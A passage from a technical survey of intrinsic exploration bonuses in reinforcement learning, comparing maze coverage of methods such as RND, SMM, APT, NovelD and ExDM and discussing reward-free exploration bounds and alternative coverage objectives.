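A state in a sparse area is far from its neighbours, so it gets a high reward. In two dimensions, ten times the distance means a hundredth of the density and 4.6 nats more reward. APT (active pre-training), which Hao Liu and Pieter Abbeel introduced in 2021, is based on this idea.

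In the key-and-door example, the unvisited state (1,1) is one unit away from both visited states. Its nearest-neighbour reward stays high even if the agent has visited those two states thousands of times, because the reward in this example depends on distance, not on a network's training.

But the method only works if the distances are meaningful. As with RND in the spiral maze, visits on one side of a wall can make the other side seem familiar. With images, the difference between two frames may mostly reflect a flickering light. APT therefore measures distances in a learned representation of the state, but this can merge different places or separate identical ones. SUN's neighbour counts also depend on a meaningful distance. In the U-Maze test of Pratticò and colleagues, APT's final policy covered about as much from images as from positions, while SMM's covered less than half as much. This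 fits the idea that nearest-neighbour methods work better with images, but APT and SMM differ in other ways too.

### Similar objectives, very different coverage

Le Tolguenec, Besse and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration by Running Away from the Past*, tested RND, SMM, APT and their own method, RAMP, in the same environments without a task reward. RAMP rewards the agent for making its present visits differ from its past ones. Let ρ be the current policy's state marginal, μ the distribution of stored past states and β the weight of new data. The version called RAMP-KL uses the reward

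$$r(s)=\log\frac{\rho(s)}{\beta\rho(s)+(1-\beta)\mu(s)}$$

It trains a classifier to tell current states from a mixture of current and past ones, instead of estimating each distribution separately. If a state is ten times as common among the current states as in the mixture, the classifier learns odds of ten to one, and the reward is log 10 ≈ 2.3 nats.

A second version, RAMP-W, replaces the KL divergence with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The distance between two states is the number of steps the agent needs to get from one to the other.

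The table shows part of the results. Coverage is the number of cells the agent reached at any time in training, as a percentage of the number reached in the best run in that environment. The cells cover the agent's position in the mazes, the object's position in the two Fetch robot-arm tasks, and the body's position for Ant and HalfCheetah. All methods used soft actor-critic as the learning algorithm, and the soft actor-critic row shows it without a bonus.

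| Method | Easy maze | Hard maze | U-maze | FetchPush | FetchSlide | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT | 98.4 | 77.5 | 89.5 | 90.9 | 95.4 | 7.7 | 93.4 |
| RAMP-KL | 98.5 | 71.2 | 79.6 | 23.6 | 35.6 | 1.2 | 29.8 |
| RAMP-W | 100.0 | 70.5 | 89.5 | 34.2 | 51.1 | 78.4 | 40.3 |
| SMM | 56.3 | 42.9 | 48.2 | 69.1 | 65.0 | 10.6 | 58.9 |
| RND | 27.1 | 27.3 | 26.9 | 21.9 | 54.7 | 4.6 | 19.1 |
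| Soft actor-critic | 27.4 | 27.7 | 27.1 | 21.2 | 47.1 | 4.4 | 18.4 |

APT and RAMP-KL had similar coverage in the mazes, but APT covered almost four times as much in FetchPush. Le Tolguenec and colleagues write that the two methods "essentially maximize the same objective" with different density estimators, and conclude that the choice of estimator matters. They also credit APT's learned representation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the estimator's effect.

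RAMP-KL and APT also have slightly different objectives. RAMP starts from a lower bound on how fast the entropy of the agent's past visits grows. This bound includes the state entropy of the current policy, but the algorithm replaces that term with action entropy. The rest of the objective is largest when the agent spends all its time in a single state it has never visited, so RAMP-KL gives the agent less incentive than APT does to spread out within an episode.

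On Ant, RAMP-KL did worse than having no bonus. Each state has 113 variables, including the forces on the joints, so the agent can keep finding unfamiliar states by moving its legs in new ways without going anywhere. A bonus can therefore be high in rare states without leading the agent to cover the floor. RAMP-W did far better because reaching a distant position takes many steps.

SMM covered more than RND in every column of the table, and in 10 of the 11 environments in the full study. But RND's coverage was within about one percentage point of soft actor-critic without a bonus, also in 10 of the 11. This suggests that the RND bonus had almost no effect, perhaps because of its scale or because it faded too quickly. ICM, which also uses a prediction error, covered 84% in the easy maze, and Diaz-Bone and colleagues improved the coverage of a running robot by adding RND to soft actor-critic.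 The study therefore shows that this version of RND failed, not that density models generally produce a better signal than prediction errors.

### The same maze, seen as a grid or as an image

Even an exact count can mislead the agent if it is a count of the wrong thing. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni, 2025) compares four intrinsic rewards in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with rooms, keys and doors. The four are a count bonus of 1/√N, ICM, action entropy, and DIAYN, which trains a set of distinct skills. The agent also received the task's reward and saw only part of the grid at a time, either as a compact code listing the nearby objects or as a colour image.

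With the compact code, the agent trained on the count bonus learned fastest in every environment. The bonus was also the best method in the largest key-and-door task, where action entropy and DIAYN performed poorly. Maps of visits showed that the agent with the count bonus covered the grid most evenly.

When the observations were images, Kayal and colleagues had to group similar ones before counting them. Their program turned each image into a list of features, multiplied the list by a random matrix and kept only the signs of the results, so that images with the same signs shared a count. This version did poorly in most environments. Action entropy, which doesn't depend on recognising states, was less affected and had slightly higher returns in two of them.

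The rooms and the bonus formula were the same in both cases, so the change in ranking comes from the observations. It doesn't come only from their effect on the bonus, because the policy network also had to learn from images, which makes the task harder. Kayal and colleagues didn't test RND or SMM, so the study can't show which works better with images.

The compact code has a weakness too, because it counts views exactly but can't distinguish places that share a view. In a large empty room, many positions look identical to an agent that sees only its surroundings. After 1,000 visits to one of these positions, the bonus is about 0.03 in all of them, including those the agent has never entered.

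### What would show that a bonus tracks visits

This question can't be settled from the existing measurements. The KL divergence in the DRND study is poorly suited to detecting the most harmful error, a state that wrongly gets no bonus. It weights each state by its actual share of the bonus, so such a state adds nothing directly. If 100 states should have equal bonuses and one gets none, the divergence is only 0.01, far below DRND's 0.048. The comparison with 1/√n also can't include unvisited states, because 1/√0 is undefined.

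A better test would use environments where a program knows the true state and can count every visit, even if the agent sees only images. One agent would explore and record its whole history. Each method's networks would then train on this same history in the same order, so that differences between the signals wouldn't be due to agents having taken different paths. At several points in training, the researchers would compute the bonus for every reachable state and report:

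- how many unvisited states have a lower bonus than the typical visited state;
- how much the bonus varies among states with the same number of visits;
- how quickly it falls as visits increase, compared with 1/√n;
- whether these results hold when the observations change from coordinates to images, or when someone adds noise.

The unvisited states should include states in the gaps between familiar ones, like the hole in the circle, and new combinations of familiar features, like the key at the door. States far from all the data are too easy a test, since even ordinary RND often gives them a high bonus.

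The researchers would also need to run agents that follow each bonus and compare them with one whose bonus is computed from the true counts. If the true counts led to much better coverage with the same learning algorithm, the learned bonus would be the problem. If they didn't, the agent would have a good enough signal and be failing for another reason, such as being unable to return to the rare states.

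## Which parts of mazes and rooms go unvisited

An agent can accurately measure how familiar a state is and still never reach much of its environment. Two research groups ran both RND and SMM without a task reward in nearly the same set of mazes. In most layouts, agents using either method had visited less than half of the maze after 100,000 steps.

### Seven mazes and 100,000 steps

The mazes come from Maze2D, a set of two-dimensional layouts in which the agent observes its coordinates and chooses how to move. In *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained each method for 100,000 steps, divided into 2,000 episodes of 50 steps. Coverage included every cell the agent visited during training, so SMM is not disadvantaged if its mixture of past policies is never run.

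The table gives the mean and standard deviation over ten runs. TEB is the method that Liang and colleagues propose.

| Layout | RND | SMM | TEB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square-a | 42% ± 10 | 42% ± 10 | 87% ± 7 |
| Square-b | 60% ± 13 | 35% ± 14 | 85% ± 7 |
| Square-c | 39% ± 12 | 32% ± 7 | 74% ± 4 |
| Square-d | 37% ± 4 | 35% ± 2 | 77% ± 4 |
| Corridor2 | 63% ± 10 | 84% ± 4 | 93% ± 2 |
| Square-tree | 28% ± 9 | 25% ± 2 | 50% ± 4 |
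| Square-bottleneck | 32% ± 9 | 34% ± 6 | 47% ± 3 |

In five of the seven layouts, RND and SMM differed by at most seven points, which could be due to chance. The differences in the other two are too large to be explained by chance. RND covered 25 points more than SMM in Square-b (95% confidence interval about 12 to 38), but 21 points less in Corridor2 (about 14 to 28).

These runs are very short for RND, whose original Atari runs took nearly 500 million steps. Longer runs might not have helped much, though. Liang and colleagues report that RND's coverage levelled off early, while the coverage of CeSD, the best baseline in most layouts, was still rising slowly at the end.

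TEB rewards the agent for moving away from the average of its stored experience. The program draws a batch of past transitions, averages them and measures the distance Φ(s) between the agent's predicted next state and that average. Predicted rewards also count towards the distance, but they carry no information in a maze without rewards. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

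With γ = 0.99, an agent that moves from a distance of 1 to a distance of 1.1 earns 0.99 × 1.1 − 1 = 0.089. If it moves back, it loses 0.11.

This bonus works well without a task reward, but the reason isn't obvious. Liang and colleagues prove that adding it to a task reward doesn't change which policy is best. If the task reward is zero everywhere, all policies are equally good, so the theorem implies that the bonus shouldn't favour any of them. Over a long enough run, the agent's gains from moving away and losses from coming back add up to the same total whatever it does. TEB's exploration must therefore come from something the theorem doesn't cover. Possible sources include the average, which shifts as new data arrive, and the 50-step limit, which may end an episode before the agent has to come back.

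### Better coverage with nearly the same objective

Ying, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Diffusion Model for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, used the same budget of 100,000 steps and ten runs per method. Six of their seven layouts were also the same, but they used Square-large, a more complicated maze, in place of Corridor2.

ExDM adds random noise to stored states and trains a diffusion model to predict that noise. The model tends to make larger errors on states that are rare in the replay buffer, and the agent receives this error as its bonus. This error is a proxy for −log of the state's density in the buffer, so ExDM has almost the same objective as SMM with a uniform target. MEPOL, one of the baselines, also has almost the same objective, and it estimates state entropy from the distances between neighbouring states.

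| Layout | RND | SMM | MEPOL | ExDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square-a | 50% ± 14 | 47% ± 13 | 98% ± 3 | 99% ± 2 |
| Square-b | 39% ± 8 | 45% ± 20 | 99% ± 2 | 99% ± 1 |
| Square-c | 52% ± 16 | 36% ± 8 | 96% ± 7 | 98% ± 2 |
| Square-d | 32% ± 5 | 28% ± 4 | 77% ± 1 | 78% ± 1 |
| Square-tree | 28% ± 6 | 25% ± 2 | 89% ± 6 | 91% ± 1 |
| Square-bottleneck | 33% ± 6 | 41% ± 13 | 62% ± 1 | 75% ± 15 |
| Square-large | 33% ± 8 | 34% ± 10 | 59% ± 4 | 71% ± 7 |

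SMM's low coverage probably comes from how this version estimates densities or trains its policies. The goal of visiting all states evenly can't be the cause, since MEPOL and ExDM share that goal and covered about twice as much as SMM or more in most of these mazes.

The two studies rank RND and SMM in opposite orders in Square-b. RND covered 60% in the first study and 39% in the second, a 21-point difference that is almost as large as the gap between RND and SMM in the first study. In the second study, none of the seven gaps between RND and SMM is clearly larger than chance would produce, allowing for the number of comparisons.

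The studies measure coverage on different grids. Ying and colleagues used cells 0.01 wide, while Liang and colleagues used cells 0.1 wide for Square-tree and Square-bottleneck and 0.05 wide for the rest. If the units are the same, each larger cell contains 25 or 100 of the smaller ones. A finer grid usually lowers coverage, because an agent can enter a large cell without visiting most of the small ones inside it. But this effect can't explain why RND scored higher on the finer grid in Square-a and lower in Square-b.

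The denominator may also include places no agent could reach in time. In Square-d, four methods stopped between 74% and 78%, each with a standard deviation of only one point, and TEB reached 77% in its own study. This close agreement suggests that the layout or episode length limits coverage. If the limit is 78%, RND's 32% is about 41% of what an agent could have covered.

Neither table includes an agent that acts at random, so the 42% coverage in Square-a may be no better than random movement would achieve. In the ROVER study, random actions covered 76% of the U-Maze, more than the final policy of either RND or SMM.

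### Turns and dead ends

Liang and colleagues also mapped the visited cells. Most of the baselines, such as RND in Square-a and Square-tree, explored only the area near the start and typically stalled at turns. Ying and colleagues likewise found that all the baselines got stuck at a corner of a wall in Square-bottleneck and Square-large.

Neither group tested why turns are difficult, but one reason may be the small amount of random movement. Both studies add noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the agent's actions. If an agent has learned to move right at the full speed of 1 and reaches a corner where the passage turns upwards, noise shifts it up or down by about 0.2 per step, and these shifts partly cancel. After n steps the agent has typically drifted 0.2√n, so it takes 25 steps, or half an episode in the TEB study, to drift as far as one deliberate step upwards would take it. Meanwhile,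 the bonus at the corner fades. RND may also give a low bonus to positions just round the corner because their coordinates are similar to those already visited, as it probably did in the spiral maze.

The results for Corridor2 fit this explanation. Liang and colleagues place corridors among their simpler layouts, and SMM covered 84% of Corridor2, more than any method except TEB. SMM never covered more than 42% of a square layout. The layouts may differ in size as well as shape, so this comparison alone can't show that turns are the cause.

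Turns hinder exploration even more if the agent isn't allowed to touch the walls. In *Exploration by Learning Diverse Skills through Successor State Measures*, Le Tolguenec, Teichteil-Konigsbuch and colleagues (2024) built three mazes in which hitting a wall ends the episode, so an agent that takes a corner too wide loses its remaining steps.

LEADS trains six policies, called skills, to explore different areas. For each skill, it estimates how likely the agent is to reach any state from any other. It then picks a target that the skill reaches more often than the other skills and earlier policies do, and trains the skill to go there more. The table gives the final coverage over five runs, as a percentage of the coverage in the best run by any method in the same maze.

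| Method | Easy | U | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| RND | 76.6% ± 14.5 | 39.6% ± 9.9 | 30.8% ± 4.3 |
| SMM | 100.0% ± 0.0 | 70.6% ± 3.7 | 53.4% ± 0.5 |
| NGU | 86.8% ± 8.4 | 73.4% ± 6.0 | 57.2% ± 17.0 |
| LEADS | 100.0% ± 0.0 | 96.0% ± 6.1 | 90.8% ± 8.6 |

The other baselines, DIAYN, LSD, CSD and METRA, learn distinct skills, and all four covered more of every maze than RND did. One can't compare these figures with those from Maze2D, because they are relative to the best run and Le Tolguenec and colleagues don't state how many steps they are for.

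SMM beat RND in all three mazes, and in U and Hard the gap is far too large to be due to chance. But SMM had six policies and RND had one, so part of SMM's lead may come from dividing the maze among them. The version of SMM also matters. In the later RAMP study, by the same lead author, SMM covered only 56% of a maze also called Easy.

NGU covered nearly twice as much as RND in U and Hard. This fits the idea that RND stalls because the bonus along the path has faded, since NGU's bonus returns in every episode.

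### Several frontiers at once

A branching maze has several unexplored areas at once. Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue in *NovelD* (2021) that RND tends to pursue one of these and neglect the others. They compare this to a depth-first search, which follows one path to its end before trying the next. They also connect this tendency to detachment, the loss of half-explored areas, which Go-Explore's archive prevents.

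They propose to reward the agent for crossing from familiar to unfamiliar states, and not for every state that is somewhat unfamiliar:

$$r(s,s')=\max\{\nu(s')-\alpha\,\nu(s),\,0\}\cdot\mathbf{1}\bigl(n_{\text{ep}}(s')=1\bigr)$$

Here ν is the novelty of a state, measured by RND's prediction error, and α is a constant. The last factor is one if this is the agent's first visit to s′ in the current episode and zero otherwise. Without it, the agent could collect the bonus repeatedly by stepping back and forth across the same boundary.

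Zhang and colleagues illustrate the effect with two paths, one that stays in a partly familiar area and one that crosses a very familiar area before entering a new one. The last row of the table repeats their calculation for α = 0.5, the value that worked best in their experiments.

| | Path that stays inside | Path that reaches a new area |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the states | 1, then 0.5 five times | 1, then 0.1 four times, then 2 |
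| Total bonus with RND | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Total bonus with NovelD, α = 1 | 0 | 1.9 |
| Total bonus with NovelD, α = 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.1 |

RND gives slightly more total reward for the path that discovers nothing, because its many small bonuses add up to more than the other path's single large bonus. NovelD gives more reward for the path to the new area, though with α = 0.5 the agent still gets some reward for staying inside.

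They tested this without a task reward in an environment with four separate corridors, 40, 10, 30 and 10 cells long, that start from the same entrance. The agents learned with deep Q-learning. The table shows the average number of visits to each corridor, in thousands, over four runs. Two of the agents used exact visit counts instead of RND's error.

| Bonus | 40 cells | 10 cells | 30 cells | 10 cells | Entropy across corridors |
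|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit counts | 66 | 8 | 23 | 13 | 1.06 bits |
| NovelD with visit counts | 26 | 28 | 25 | 29 | 1.97 bits |
| RND | 0.2 | 70 | 0.2 | 26 | 0.24 bits |
| NovelD with RND's error | 27 | 23 | 31 | 26 | 1.96 bits |

RND neglected most of the environment. Its agents made only about 0.4% of their visits to the two long corridors, which contain 70 of the 90 cells. This doesn't look like a depth-first search, because the agents spent nearly all their time in the short corridors, where there was the least to discover. The number of visits to each short corridor varied widely between runs, while the average entropy within a run was very low. Each agent probably settled in a single short corridor, and which one was a matter of chance.

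The agent with exact counts also explored unevenly, although it spent more time in the longest corridor. It neglected the others even though it had no network that could misjudge how familiar they were. Even a perfectly accurate bonus can therefore leave an agent stuck on one frontier. Taking the difference in novelty between neighbouring states corrected this, both with exact counts and with RND's prediction error.

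NovelD spread its visits evenly over the corridors but not over the cells. It made about 675 visits per cell in the longest corridor and 2,300 per cell in the first short one. An agent that visited all 90 cells equally often would have an entropy across corridors of 1.75 bits, lower than NovelD's 1.96. The table also doesn't show how far into each corridor the agents went. It is unclear how long they trained, since the paper gives 3,000 episodes in one place and 600 in another.

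Another way to handle several frontiers is to assign them to different policies, as SM4 and LEADS do. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Complementary Routes for Scouting Persimmon Orchards during Shoot Growth with CoverShare*, measured how much this helps on a simulated road network in an orchard. They trained six policies together and gave more of the exploration bonus to those that visited places the others missed. With 40 actions per route, the six policies together observed an average of 17.8 of the orchard's 107 sections, compared with 8.3 for a single policy run six times. Extending each of the six routes to 120 actions raised the average to 28.4, which still left almost three quarters of the sections unseen.

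### Doors and narrow passages

Zhang and colleagues also compared RND with NovelD, without a task reward, in a chain of seven MiniGrid rooms connected by doors that the agent had to open. RND's agent entered the second room sooner, but NovelD's found all seven rooms within five million steps, while RND's had not got past the fifth after nearly ten million.

Maps of the bonus in a similar environment with three rooms suggest why. NovelD's bonus was high only in the first room until the agent opened the door, when the high bonus shifted to the second room. RND's bonus was spread over both rooms, so its agent could keep earning rewards without going on to the third. This matches the prediction from the two-path example, but the evidence for the seven rooms comes from a single fixed layout.

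When agents also received the task's reward, NovelD solved every static MiniGrid task that Zhang and colleagues tried, while all the baselines scored zero on half of them. Part of NovelD's advantage comes from counting only the first visit to a state in each episode. Adding this rule to ordinary RND improved its scores, though not to NovelD's level.

Bottlenecks don't always stop RND and SMM. Both found every room during training in ROVER's five-room environment, which was small and had long episodes.

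The effect of narrow passages is less clear in Maze2D. RND covered 32% or 33% of Square-bottleneck, about as much as it covered of Square-d or Square-tree, so it may have stalled at a turn before reaching the difficult passage. The stronger methods' results show clearer signs of a barrier. MEPOL and RE3, another entropy-based method, both covered 62%, with a standard deviation of one point. ExDM averaged 75% with a standard deviation of 15 points, which could mean that some of its runs got through an opening that the others missed.

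Bottlenecks also make some areas of the Hard maze difficult to reach. Le Tolguenec and colleagues mapped where LEADS, DIAYN and LSD went in this maze, and only LEADS reached every part.

### Large indoor scenes

Real buildings combine all these obstacles, and an agent with a camera also has to recognise where it is. In *Latent State-Predictive Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Wang, Zhao and colleagues trained agents in Habitat, a simulator with realistic indoor scenes. The agents saw only images from a front camera and received a reward of 1 for reaching a distant goal and 0 otherwise.

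In the first example, RND's agent never left a small part of the room and failed to reach the goal. The test had a task reward, but the agent could receive it only by reaching the goal. If the agent also never reached the goal during training, it was learning from its exploration bonus alone.

Their own method, LSPE, encodes each image as a short list of numbers and trains a diffusion model to predict what the agent will see several steps later. It then picks a random direction in the space of these codes. The bonus is how far the agent's step moves the predicted future along that direction, multiplied by how uncertain the predictions are along it. Flickering light that the encoder ignores therefore adds nothing to the bonus.

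Wang and colleagues tested LSPE and the baselines in four simulated homes with one or two floors and six or nine rooms. LSPE reached the goal about 90% of the time in the easiest home and nearly 50% of the time in the hardest, and the baselines did worse in all four. These figures measure success at finding a goal rather than coverage of the rooms, since an agent can reach one distant room every time and still miss the others.

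They also tested the trained policies on a four-legged robot in three physical spaces. The table gives the success rates, including those for LSPE without its exploration bonus.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| RND | 49.8% | 27.2% | 19.8% |
| LSPE without its bonus | 45.5% | 40.2% | 30.3% |
| LSPE | 91.5% | 85.2% | 78.4% |

In the two harder spaces, LSPE did better than RND even when LSPE had no bonus, so much of RND's difficulty there seems to come from how it represents images. Wang and colleagues also write that the baselines trained on the same real-world datasets. If so, RND's low scores on the robot can't be due to worse data collection, and they give little evidence of where it would have explored.

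These experiments also do not show that size alone is the problem. In Square-large, where the agent observed its coordinates and needed no camera, RND covered 33%, the same share as in Square-bottleneck. Wang and colleagues did not test SMM.

### Who runs the comparison

TEB, ExDM, LEADS, NovelD, LSPE, ROVER and RAMP were each compared with RND by the researchers who proposed them. Researchers usually know their own method best and choose both the environments and the baselines. This may favor the new method, but it doesn't make the results wrong.

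The choice of baselines matters in Maze2D. Liang and colleagues conclude that TEB explores better than existing methods, but they didn't compare it with MEPOL, RE3 or CIC, which were on average the three strongest baselines in the ExDM study. In Square-tree, TEB covered 50%, while MEPOL and CIC covered 89% in the ExDM study. The studies used different grids, but this is unlikely to explain the gap, because CeSD scored about the same in both (40% and 37%).

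Ying and colleagues included these stronger baselines, but their headline claim of up to 51% higher coverage seems to compare ExDM with CIC in Square-large, where ExDM covered 71% and CIC covered 47%. ExDM's coverage was 20% higher than MEPOL's, which was 59%. ExDM also needs about six times as much computing time per step as RND, but with equal computing time in Square-large it still covered 40% to RND's 33%.

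A neutral test would need to be run by researchers who have no method in the comparison, or at least to use layouts, grids and baselines fixed in advance. Each method should get the same amount of tuning, on mazes outside the test. The baselines should include random actions and a strong entropy-based method such as MEPOL. Coverage would count only the cells an agent can reach within one episode, which a planning program that knows the map could work out.

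The mazes should come in pairs that differ in a single feature, so that the causes can be separated. One pair might have corridors of the same length with and without turns, another might have the same rooms with wide or narrow doors, and a third might have the same total area in one branch or in four. Testing agents on each pair with coordinates and again with camera images would separate the difficulty of the layout from the difficulty of recognising places. The researchers should also record when each agent first enters each part of the maze, since the final coverage percentage doesn't show where an agent stopped.

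Such a test would also need many more runs. If coverage varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, as RND's often does in Maze2D, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points requires about 63 runs of each method. A difference of 2 points, like the one between RND and SMM in Square-bottleneck in the TEB study, requires nearly 400 runs of each.

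## Is uniform coverage the right target?

In the maze studies, an agent gets as much credit for reaching a dead end as for reaching the cell next to the exit. That is reasonable if nobody knows which cell will matter later. Suppose a later task has a goal hidden in one of N cells, and in each episode the agent checks one cell, drawn at random from its state marginal. If the agent spends a fraction d of its time in the goal cell, it needs 1/d episodes on average to find the goal. With uniform coverage, this average is N wherever the goal is. Because the fractions add up to one, any other distribution gives some cell less than 1/N, and a goal there takes more than N episodes on average to find.

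### When some goals are likelier than others

A designer may know that some goals are more likely than others. Lee and colleagues work out the best target distribution for this case. A task draws a goal g with known probability p(g), and the agent repeats its exploring policy in independent episodes until one of them visits the goal. If an episode visits g with probability q(g), the agent needs 1/q(g) episodes on average. The chance of visiting g at some point in an episode is at least the chance of being there at one randomly chosen step, which is the state marginal ρ(g). Therefore

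$$\mathbb{E}[\text{episodes}]\le\sum_g\frac{p(g)}{\rho(g)}$$

The right-hand side is smallest when ρ(g) is proportional to the square root of p(g). The table compares three targets when the goal is in A, B, C or D with probabilities 64%, 16%, 16% and 4%, respectively.

| Target distribution | A, B, C, D | Bound on episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 4 |
| Same as the goals | 64%, 16%, 16%, 4% | 4 |
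| Square root | 44%, 22%, 22%, 11% | 3.24 |

An agent that copies the goal distribution takes 25 episodes on average to find a goal in D, so copying the distribution is no better than ignoring it. Taking the square root of the goal probabilities gives unlikely goals a larger share of the agent's time than their probability. If all goals are equally likely, the best target is uniform.

Lee and colleagues call the resulting policy optimal for a class of goal-reaching tasks, but they only minimise an upper bound on the expected number of episodes needed to reach the goal. Two agents with the same state marginal can need very different numbers of episodes. An agent that picks one of four rooms at random and stays there for the whole episode needs four episodes on average to find a goal, while an agent that tours all four rooms in every episode needs one. The bound is four for both. The proof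 also assumes that the agent learns nothing from failed episodes. An agent that visits one room per episode but never searches the same room twice needs only 2.5 episodes on average.

The formula also stops being exact when getting close to the goal counts as reaching it. For example, if three cells are in a row, each is equally likely to be the goal, and a neighbouring cell counts as close enough, an agent that stays in the middle cell succeeds every time. Under the formula, it would spend only 38% of its time there and 31% at each end, which gives a bound of 1.3 episodes instead of 1. The error arises because the agent's share of time near a goal is treated in one step of the proof as its share at a single point, which is correct only when the permitted distance shrinks to zero.

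### States that no policy can reach often

The proof assumes that the agent can match whatever target the designer chooses, which may be impossible. Suppose no policy reaches a particular state in more than one episode in 1,000. The agent then needs about 100,000 episodes to collect 100 visits, even if it always tries to reach that state. From those visits, it could estimate the probability of a 50:50 outcome to within about five percentage points.

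*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by requiring exploration to collect enough data to compute good policies later, rather than to visit states evenly. The agent first explores without a reward. It then receives a reward function, possibly chosen by an adversary, and must compute a near-optimal policy using only the data it has collected. The reward at each step is between 0 and 1, so an episode of H steps earns at most H.

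This limit makes it safe to ignore very rare states. In an episode of ten steps, an agent that is completely wrong about the state in the example loses at most 10 points in one episode out of 1,000, or an average of 0.01 points per episode. Jin and colleagues call a state δ-significant at a given step if some policy reaches it at that step with probability at least δ. If the agent ignores every state below this threshold, the total error is at most H²Sδ, where S is the number of states. They set δ to ε/(2SH²), which keeps this error to at most half of the permitted loss ε.

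The threshold has to be low because many small errors can add up. With 100 states, ten steps and a permitted loss of 0.1, the threshold is one in 200,000, so the agent would still have to explore the state in the example. If the agent ignored every state it could reach only once in 1,000 episodes, the bound on the error would be 10 points, which is the highest possible return.

The algorithm works as follows:

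1. For each state and each step of the episode, reward the agent only for being in that state at that step. Train on this reward and keep all the policies from training.
2. Before each new episode, pick one of these policies at random, follow it and record what happens.
3. Estimate the transition probabilities from the records.
4. When a task reward arrives, plan a policy in the estimated environment.

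Like SMM, this method explores with a mixture of saved policies, but its target for each state depends on how reachable the state is, rather than being uniform. If the best policy for reaching a significant state gets there with probability λ, the mixture reaches that state and takes any given action there with probability at least λ/(2SAH), where A is the number of actions. A state that the agent can reach at most a tenth of the time is therefore guaranteed a tenth as many visits as one it can always reach.

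### When ignoring a rare state is costly

A state's significance depends on how reliably the best policy for reaching it gets there, not on how often an untrained agent does. For example, a room behind a door that opens only after ten particular actions in order is significant, because a policy that takes those actions gets in every time.

The limit on rewards matters more. If the rare state is an accident that loses the agent 10,000 points, one accident in 1,000 episodes lowers its average score by 10 points per episode, as much as it could otherwise earn. The designer could divide all rewards by 10,000 to bring them back within the limit, but would then have to divide ε by 10,000 too. The threshold for ignoring states would fall by the same factor, and the number of episodes, which grows as 1/ε², would rise by a factor of 100 million.

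Longer episodes can also make a rare state common. If each attempt to reach a state takes one step and succeeds one time in 1,000, an agent with ten steps per episode rarely gets there. With 5,000 steps, it gets there in 99.3% of episodes. The guarantee covers only later tasks whose episodes are as long as those used for exploration.

### The price of preparing for every reward

Jin and colleagues prove that their algorithm needs about H⁵S²A/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithms and a term that matters less when ε is small, and that any algorithm needs at least about H²S²A/ε². For a single reward known in advance, the number of episodes grows with S instead of S², so preparing for every reward increases it by a factor of S.

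Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, raise the lower limit to H³S²A/ε² for environments whose transition probabilities may change from step to step. An algorithm from 2021 already achieves this, apart from logarithms, so the remaining gap is closed. They also study an easier problem, in which the later reward comes from a limited list of candidates. Their algorithm then needs about

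$$\frac{H^3SA}{\epsilon^2}+\frac{H^4S^2A}{\epsilon}$$

episodes. The best earlier result had the same first term, but its second term was H⁶S⁴A⁴/ε.

With 100 states, four actions, ten steps and a permitted loss ε of 0.1, preparing for any reward takes about 4 billion episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Preparing only for a list of candidate rewards takes about as many, because the first term in its formula is 40 million but the second is 4 billion. The list starts to take fewer episodes when ε is below about 1/H, which is 0.1 here. With ε = 0.01, preparing for the list takes about 44 billion episodes, while preparing for any reward takes 400 billion. The earlier algorithm's second term is about 2.6 × 10¹⁷ even with ε = 0.1. These formulas are useful for comparing algorithms in the worst case, but they don't predict how many episodes a particular environment would need.

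Ridel and Cohen's agent explores with a bonus of 1/(c + n), where n is the number of times it has taken an action in a state at a given step and c is a constant. This is close to the 1/n bonus, which shrinks too fast for tasks with rewards. The fast decrease is acceptable here because the bonus only has to spread the visits, and a separate penalty accounts for the agent's uncertainty when it later plans for a reward. The bonus is roughly the slope of log d, where d is the share of visits, so the algorithm approximately maximises the sum of log d over all states, actions and steps.

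Ridel and Cohen prefer this sum to state entropy partly because, they say, entropy maximisation "requires sample complexity that scales with" the fifth power of the number of states, S. They cite Jin and colleagues, who show only that S⁵ scaling is enough and say that a sharper analysis may be possible. Ridel and Cohen's calculation also uses the average of log d instead of entropy, so it doesn't show that entropy is the worse objective.

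### How much one neglected state should count

A better argument against entropy is that it barely registers a single neglected state. *From Relative Entropy to Minimax* defines a family of alternatives. Each state-action pair i has a weight μᵢ, which expresses how important or difficult it is to cover, and dᵢ is the agent's share of time on that pair. The agent maximises

$$U_\rho(d)=\begin{cases}\sum_i\mu_i\log d_i & \rho=1\\[4pt]\sum_i\dfrac{\mu_i^{\rho}}{1-\rho}\,d_i^{\,1-\rho} & \rho>1\end{cases}$$

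Here ρ is a number the designer chooses, not a state marginal. The benefit of spending slightly more time on pair i is (μᵢ/dᵢ)^ρ. If one pair has a tenth of its intended share and another has half, visiting the first is five times as valuable when ρ = 1 and 25 times as valuable when ρ = 2.

With ρ = 1, the objective is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from the weights to the agent's distribution, which is the reverse of SMM's divergence. With ρ = 2, the agent minimises the sum of μᵢ²/dᵢ. As ρ goes to infinity, the objective depends only on the worst-covered pair, so the agent minimises the largest ratio μᵢ/dᵢ, which is minimax coverage.

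The next table compares two agents on these measures in an environment with 100 equally important states. The first agent divides almost all its time evenly among 99 states and spends a millionth of it in the last one. The second spends half its time in one state and divides the rest evenly among the others.

| Measure | Uniform coverage | Neglects one state | Half its time in one state |
|---|---|---|---|
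| State entropy (higher is better) | 6.64 bits | 6.63 bits | 4.31 bits |
| ρ = 1: KL divergence from the weights | 0 | 0.08 nats | 0.64 nats |
| ρ = 2: sum of μ²/d | 1 | 101 | 1.96 |
| Minimax: largest μ/d | 1 | 10,000 | 1.98 |

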